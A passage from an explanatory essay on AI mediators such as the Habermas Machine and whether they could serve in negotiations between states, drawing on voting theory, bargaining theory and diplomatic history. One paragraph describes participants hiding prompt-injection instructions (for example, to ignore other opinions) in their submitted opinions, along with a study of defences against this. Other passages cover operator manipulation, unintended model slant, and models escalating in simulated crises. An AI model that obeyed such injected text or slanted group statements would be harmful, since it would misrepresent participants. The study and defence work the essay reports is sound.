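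The 2026 follow-up recommends testing this procedure but reports no tests, and even the procedure's tables of ten are twice the size of the largest groups in the experiments. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) compared ways of summarising European Parliament debates. When models summarised a debate in one pass, they under-represented speakers from the middle of it. Summarising in stages largely fixed this, but it also showed that the summaries represented some parties better than others, which the stronger effect of speaking order had hidden. This is some evidence for working in stages, but nobody in the study voted on a summary or tried to reach agreement through one.

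### Sending an AI instead

Staged drafting still requires a thousand people to write, read and vote. Habermolt removes most of that work by having an agent interview its user, keep notes on their views and then join deliberations while the user is away.

As a safeguard, users can correct anything their agent does, but few do. Low and colleagues report that only eight of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were also more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Correcting the notes does not change the agent's past contributions, which the user must find and edit one by one.

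Delegation of this kind makes the legitimacy objection much stronger, because someone on Habermolt can contribute to a consensus without knowing that the deliberation took place. People in a Habermas Machine group at least write their own opinions and vote on the result.

### Manipulation by participants

The voting rule can reward a false ballot. In the earlier voting-age example, two members rank A over C over B, two rank B over C over A, and one ranks C over A over B. The compromise, C, beats both rivals 3 to 2. If A's two supporters falsely rank C last, B beats C 4 to 1, while C still beats A and A still beats B, both 3 to 2. These majorities form a cycle, so the strength of the chains decides. The strongest chain from B to C has strength 4, while the strongest from C to B runs through A and has strength 3, so C drops out. The strongest chains between A and B both have strength 3, so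 A and B tie for first.

By falsely ranking C last, A's supporters replace a certain compromise with a tie between A, their favourite, and B, the option they like least. If the tie is broken fairly, they benefit from lying only if they consider C closer in value to B than to A. B's supporters can't benefit from the same lie, because A wins outright if they rank C last.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any rule for choosing one of three or more options, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot, unless the rule lets one person dictate the result. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) reviews the search for rules that make a successful lie hard to compute. Such rules would be little help to a group of five ranking four statements, since each member has only 24 possible ballots to try. Members' ignorance of each other's opinions and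 rankings protects the group better, because they would have to guess which lie would work.

They can also lie earlier, in their written opinions. If A's supporters write that partially lowering the voting age would be worse than leaving it unchanged, the reward model may predict that they would rank C last. C could then lose the simulated election and never reach the group. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes sincere input and that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. They call for adversarial testing and for ways to detect or discourage insincere opinions.

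A cruder method is prompt injection, in which a participant hides an instruction to the machine in their text, such as an order to ignore the other opinions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, added such attacks to real opinions from the UK experiments and had ordinary language models write the consensus statements. The models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was closely divided. Defences that included a detector and further training substantially reduced the failures. The study did not test the Habermas Machine itself. Its elections might reject a hijacked draft, but only if some other drafts are unaffected, and the machine writes all 16 from the same prompt, which would include the hidden instruction.

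### The operator and the model's own slant

An operator could manipulate the outcome more easily than any participant. The machine writes 16 drafts for each statement it shows a group, so the operator could discard every draft that mentions an unwelcome option and let members vote freely on the rest. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in letting designers adjust the voting rule to strengthen minority voices, but the same adjustment could strengthen any faction the operator prefers. Publishing the code helps only if participants can confirm that the operator is running it.

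The follow-up suggests a partial safeguard, which is to show members how the machine predicts they will vote and let them correct the prediction. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, goes further and proposes tracing each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it. The system would remove an opinion, regenerate the clause and compare the results. Participants could then challenge wording that misrepresented them. The proposal is a blueprint without experimental results so far.

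A model can also slant a text when nobody intends it to. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models told to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning still shifted the opinions in them. The shift tended to follow the opinion a model gave when asked directly, but the correlation was only 0.41. For example, the models gave favourable answers about atheism but tended to shift posts against it. Asking a model about its politics is therefore a poor way to predict how it will slant a group statement.

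The *Science* paper tested for this kind of influence and found no significant link between which way a group's statements leaned and how its members' views later shifted. This is useful evidence against a large effect, but the test compares groups with one another, so it can't detect a slant that was the same in every group. Such a slant could also move separate groups in the same direction, which is the pattern seen in the virtual citizens' assembly on prisons and asylum.

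The measure only places statements between yes and no, so it would also miss a model that kept the balance but consistently gave one side's weaker arguments. The researchers were testing a system they had built to be fair, so the result is little evidence of how far an operator could deliberately slant the statements.

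## Whether the results carry over to negotiations between states

The designers of the Habermas Machine claim little about diplomacy. In the *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues list diplomatic negotiations, jury deliberation and artistic co-creation among the situations where a group must agree on a written text. The one-page summary printed with the paper adds the condition that users must be prepared to contribute in good faith.

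In the 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues describe negotiation over a shared text as a more speculative use than supporting public discussion. One of their examples is a group of states agreeing on international regulations. The parties would have to agree beforehand to use the AI, and it might handle only a first phase, leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would still take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

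### The single negotiating text

Diplomats already use a similar procedure, which is a reason to think the results could carry over. With a single negotiating text, a mediator revises one draft after each party's criticism until all accept it or talks end. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981), using the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel as an example.

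US President Jimmy Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to his country retreat for 13 days. The two leaders' first meetings went badly, so the Americans kept them mostly apart. The Americans listened to each delegation and wrote their own draft. Each side then said what was wrong with it, which is easier than offering a concession to an enemy, and the Americans rewrote it. After 23 drafts, both leaders accepted the text, and a peace treaty followed in 1979.

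The Habermas Machine follows much the same steps. It collects private opinions, writes a draft, collects private critiques and revises the draft. The method can also work with many more parties. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, committee chairs issued a single text in 1975, and about 150 states spent the next seven years revising it.

An AI could speed up some of this work, and could save months at a conference of 150 states. It could produce ten versions of a disputed clause in seconds, combine comments from dozens of delegations overnight, check a change in one article against all the others, and translate each draft.

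The machine would probably have helped much less at Camp David. The Americans were already producing almost two drafts a day, and the hard part was getting the leaders to accept them. On the eleventh day Sadat packed to leave, and Carter persuaded him to stay by warning that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States. The United States also agreed to help Israel build two air bases to replace those it would lose in Sinai. Carter could make such threats and offers because he led a powerful state, and a drafting system has no comparable power. The machine's 56% win rate against human mediators is little evidence of how it would handle this part of the job, since those mediators were amateurs who only wrote statements.

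### Vetoes and domestic audiences

The machine's voting rule compares drafts by majority, so a statement can win in a group of five even if one member finds it unacceptable. A government in that position would not sign. The rule hardly works with two parties, because the vote is tied whenever they disagree about which of two drafts is better.

In principle, this is easy to fix. Each party could mark the point in its ranking below which it would rather have no agreement, and the system could discard any draft that fell below any party's mark. The outcome would then depend heavily on where the parties said their limits were.

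Domestic politics partly sets those limits. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also needs approval from a domestic audience, such as a parliament, a ruling party or the voters. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win this approval a negotiator's win-set. A deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap. Begin, for example, made the removal of Israeli settlements from Sinai conditional on a parliamentary vote, which he won ten days after the talks ended. The law of the sea conference, however, lost American support after Ronald Reagan took office in 1981. His administration objected to the terms on seabed mining and voted against the finished convention.

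A reward model for diplomacy would therefore have to predict the reactions of people who were not at the talks. Developers could perhaps try adding simulated ballots for each parliament. But Putnam also pointed out that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can credibly say that parliament would reject anything more generous. This gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and the written opinions they gave the machine would reflect this.

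### Why governments hide what they would accept

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all. War is costly, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

Suppose two states, A and B, are disputing something worth 100 units. A expects to win 60 by fighting and B expects to win 40, but fighting would cost each of them 10. A would therefore end up with 50 and B with 30. If $x$ is A's share of a peaceful deal, $p$ is what A expects to win by fighting, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs, both prefer the deal when

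$$p-c_A < x < p+c_B$$

The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to having no deal. Here it includes any share for A between 50 and 70. A mediator who knew all these numbers could propose 60 for A and 40 for B.

The mediator does not know them, and the parties have reasons to lie. The table shows what happens if the mediator believes both sides and proposes the midpoint of the range that their claims imply:

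| A says it needs | B says it needs | Apparent range for A's share | Proposal for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (true) | 30 (true) | 50 to 70 | 60 |
| 65 | 30 (true) | 65 to 70 | 67.5 |
| 50 (true) | 45 | 50 to 55 | 52.5 |
| 65 | 45 | None | None |

Each side gains by exaggerating if the other is honest. If both exaggerate, no split satisfies both claims, and the two sides may fight a war that destroys 20 units, even though both would have accepted any split that gave A 50 to 70. A mediator that wrote better prose would not prevent this, because it would still have the wrong numbers.

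Governments have far more to lose than citizens do by being honest, although citizens can also gain by misreporting their views. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan demanded seven tons of capital ships for every ten American tons. American codebreakers read cables showing that Japan would accept six if pressed, and the American delegation held out for six until Japan agreed.

Negotiators can still disclose their limits privately to a mediator. Early in the Camp David talks, Sadat gave Carter a private list of concessions he was prepared to make. Caucus mediation is most useful in such cases, because a mediator who hears both sides' real limits can see a deal that neither side can. But Sadat trusted Carter, and wanted a better relationship with the United States whatever happened with Israel. A head of state seems very unlikely to give a language model such a list without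 very strong assurances about who else could read it.

There are limits to how far a better procedure can reward honesty. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller when each has private information, a beneficial trade is possible but not certain, and nobody outside puts in money. War differs from a sale, but the same obstacle applies to both human and AI mediators.

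A mediator can also try to correct false beliefs by telling one state how far the other is willing to go. Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator who only wants peace will struggle to be believed, because it would urge concessions whether or not the other side was ready to fight. A mediator known to favour one state is more convincing when it tells that state to back down. The Habermas Machine was trained to maximise endorsement, so a government would have good reason to discount its warnings about an opponent's resolve.

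### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon argued that a deal can fail even between honest parties, because one side will later have a reason to break it. Suppose A is growing stronger and will expect to win 80 units by fighting next year, up from 60 now. After costs of 10 each, a war next year would leave A with 70 and B with 10. If A accepts 60 today, it will want at least 70 next year, whatever it has signed. Because B expects its share to fall to between 10 and 30, it has a reason to fight now, while fighting would still bring it 30.

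No wording can make a powerful state's promise binding, because no court can force it to comply. But a treaty's terms can change what each side could gain by cheating. Under its peace treaty with Egypt, Israel left Sinai in stages over three years, both sides limited their forces near the border, and outside monitors checked that they did. An AI could suggest arrangements like these, since many past agreements contain them, but someone else would have to supply the monitors and the threat of consequences.

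Vague wording can leave the parties with different ideas of what they agreed to. After the Camp David summit, Carter believed Begin had promised to stop building settlements in the West Bank and Gaza for as long as talks on Palestinian self-government lasted, while Begin maintained that he had agreed to stop for three months. A system that checked drafts for ambiguity might have caught the discrepancy, but clearing it up at the time might also have ended the summit.

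### Secrecy, nationality and missing data

A government using an AI mediator would have to type its most sensitive positions into a computer. The machine's operator could read them, and every capable intelligence service would want to read them too. The parties could reduce this risk by running an openly available model on isolated hardware that they controlled jointly, but they would still have to agree on who would set it up.

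Russia or China might also reasonably object to the Habermas Machine because Google DeepMind is based in London and belongs to an American company, and the people whose preferences trained the system all lived in the UK. A partisan mediator can still be acceptable. Egypt accepted the United States in 1978 even though it was Israel's most important supporter, but largely because Washington could influence Israel. An American AI system wouldn't have that influence.

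A more specific concern is that the models may be biased for or against particular countries. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues gave seven language models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. All the models treated countries differently, and they often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. Newer models may behave differently, but negotiators would want the same test run on any model they planned to use.

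The lack of training data may be the hardest technical problem. The reward model learned from participants' rankings, and no similar record exists for states. Archives hold thousands of treaties and peace agreements, but a signed text shows only what the parties accepted, not which drafts each government would have ranked second or refused. Governments also change their preferences after an election or a lost battle, so even a good record might not predict the next negotiation.

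### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The closest real-world evidence comes from a conflict but did not involve its governments. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process run with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, between April and July 2024. Michiel Bakker of the Habermas Machine team is a co-author, and Andrew Konya works for Remesh, whose platform the project used.

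The organisers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three groups. Around 100 people first took part in dialogues within their own group, and then around 120 joined a dialogue across all three. Participants answered questions anonymously in their own language and voted on a sample of each other's answers, and software estimated the votes they had not cast. An algorithm selected the answers with support on all sides. GPT-4 models condensed these answers into short statements, which Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked before everyone voted on them.

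Organisers measured common ground with a rule much closer to a veto than the Habermas Machine's. If $a(s,G)$ is the share of group $G$ that agrees with statement $s$, the statement's score is

$$a_{\min}(s)=\min_G a(s,G)$$

A statement's score is its support in the least supportive group, so one with 98% support in two groups and 40% in the third scores 40%. This rule gives each group equal power, whatever its size. But individual participants had no veto, which they would have if each represented a state.

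The joint dialogue produced ten statements, five for world leaders and five for people in the region. All scored at least 84%. These four show the range:

| Statement, in short | Lowest agreement in any group |
|---|---|
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding talks | 94% |
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

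These numbers are impressive for the middle of a war, especially as many peacebuilders had doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. But the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace, and none could make commitments for a government or an armed group. The ceasefire demand also leaves out everything the warring parties were bargaining over, such as who would release whom, in what order, and who would govern Gaza afterwards. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process, like Habermolt, tends to produce bland statements, and warn that a method based only on agreement may miss common ground concrete enough for a peace deal.

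The researchers present the project as a case study, with no comparison group, and they withheld the results for each side in case someone used them to stir up division. So nobody can say how much the AI contributed. Its clearest benefits were practical. A drafting step that can take months took a few hours, and the AI made it feasible to work in Hebrew, Arabic and English at once.

Israeli participants had named justifying the 7 October attack as a red line, and some of the people reviewing the results feared that this would forbid any discussion of its causes. In the discussion that followed, they agreed to distinguish justifying the attack from explaining it. This distinction was one of the more useful breakthroughs, and it shaped the later dialogues.

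The AI in this project condensed what participants had already written. It did not invent proposals, or revise them after criticism as the Habermas Machine does. Konya and colleagues suggest trying both next, because a balanced package might win support even if its separate parts would not. Such packages are closer to how peace agreements work. Egypt wanted Sinai and Israel wanted recognition and security, and neither would have made its concession without the other's.

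### UN consultations and official use

The United Nations has used Remesh for what it calls digital dialogues since 2020, and Konya and colleagues count more than 60. In Yemen, the UN envoy's office consulted more than 500 people over two days in June 2020 about a ceasefire and the political process. In Libya, Stephanie Williams, then head of the UN mission, used the dialogues during ceasefire negotiations, with up to about 1,000 people in a session. The participants were members of the public who could not commit either side to an agreement. The software sorted and measured their answers but did not draft an agreement.

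In Putnam's terms, these dialogues can help a mediator learn what the public would accept, which may be a more realistic use of AI than drafting the deal. That knowledge would also make it harder for negotiators to exaggerate opposition at home, at least where public opinion matters to those in power. In Libya and Yemen, armed factions mattered more than public opinion.

Simulations have tested AI models as players, not as mediators. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and may break any promise. It scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. An AI system can evidently bargain well when promises aren't binding, but Cicero was trying to win, and its opponents risked only losing a game.

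Rivera and colleagues (2024) had less encouraging results in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, a single language model controlled all eight countries in a simulated two-week crisis. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and none of them acted as a mediator. No human taking part in either simulation represented a government.

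The most explicit recent statement of official use comes from Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, who said in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. According to the Russian news report *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (АПН, 2026), he described asking a model to draft a diplomatic agreement and then asking how the draft could better reflect Russia's position. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Перемовник Путіна Дмитрієв заявив, що радиться із ШІ щодо мирної угоди* (2026), presented this as advice on a peace deal with Ukraine, although the remarks it quoted do not mention Ukraine.

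Dmitriev does negotiate for a government, but he described advocacy rather than mediation. If both sides prepare this way, a mediator will receive two well-argued texts, each written to concede as little as possible. That might make the real disagreements clearer, or it might make exaggeration easier and more convincing.

As of late 2026, no published test has had people representing governments negotiate through the Habermas Machine or a similar AI mediator. The nearest precedent, which did not use a language model, comes from the law of the sea talks. National delegates there used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate how proposed fees and profit-sharing would affect the returns of a seabed mine. James Sebenius, who took part in the talks, described the model's influence in *The Computer as Mediator* (1981). The delegates used it for a factual question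 that both sides wanted answered, but not to decide what the agreement should say.

### What mediators think

Practitioners who support these tools mostly want to use them to listen to more people. UN staff who worked on the digital dialogues have advocated using AI to make peace processes more inclusive, and the Alliance for Middle East Peace was willing to try it during a war. Training is also starting to appear. The Open Knowledge Foundation's newsletter *A Peace Negotiator’s Guide to AI* (2026) announces a course for conflict mediators.

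Sceptics doubt that agreement on a text is the main product of mediation. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, told the *Guardian* when the *Science* paper came out that mediation between people with a continuing relationship can also be about teaching them how to behave towards each other. Neighbouring states have continuing relationships too. Egypt and Israel had to manage a shared border long after the drafting ended, and their officials needed to know whom to call when something went wrong.

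The AI Negotiation Forum, a group of practitioners and researchers, finds the promise of efficiency compelling but questions what will happen to human judgement and negotiating experience as AI becomes routine. It began surveying negotiators, mediators and diplomats in October 2026 and plans to discuss the findings in January 2027.
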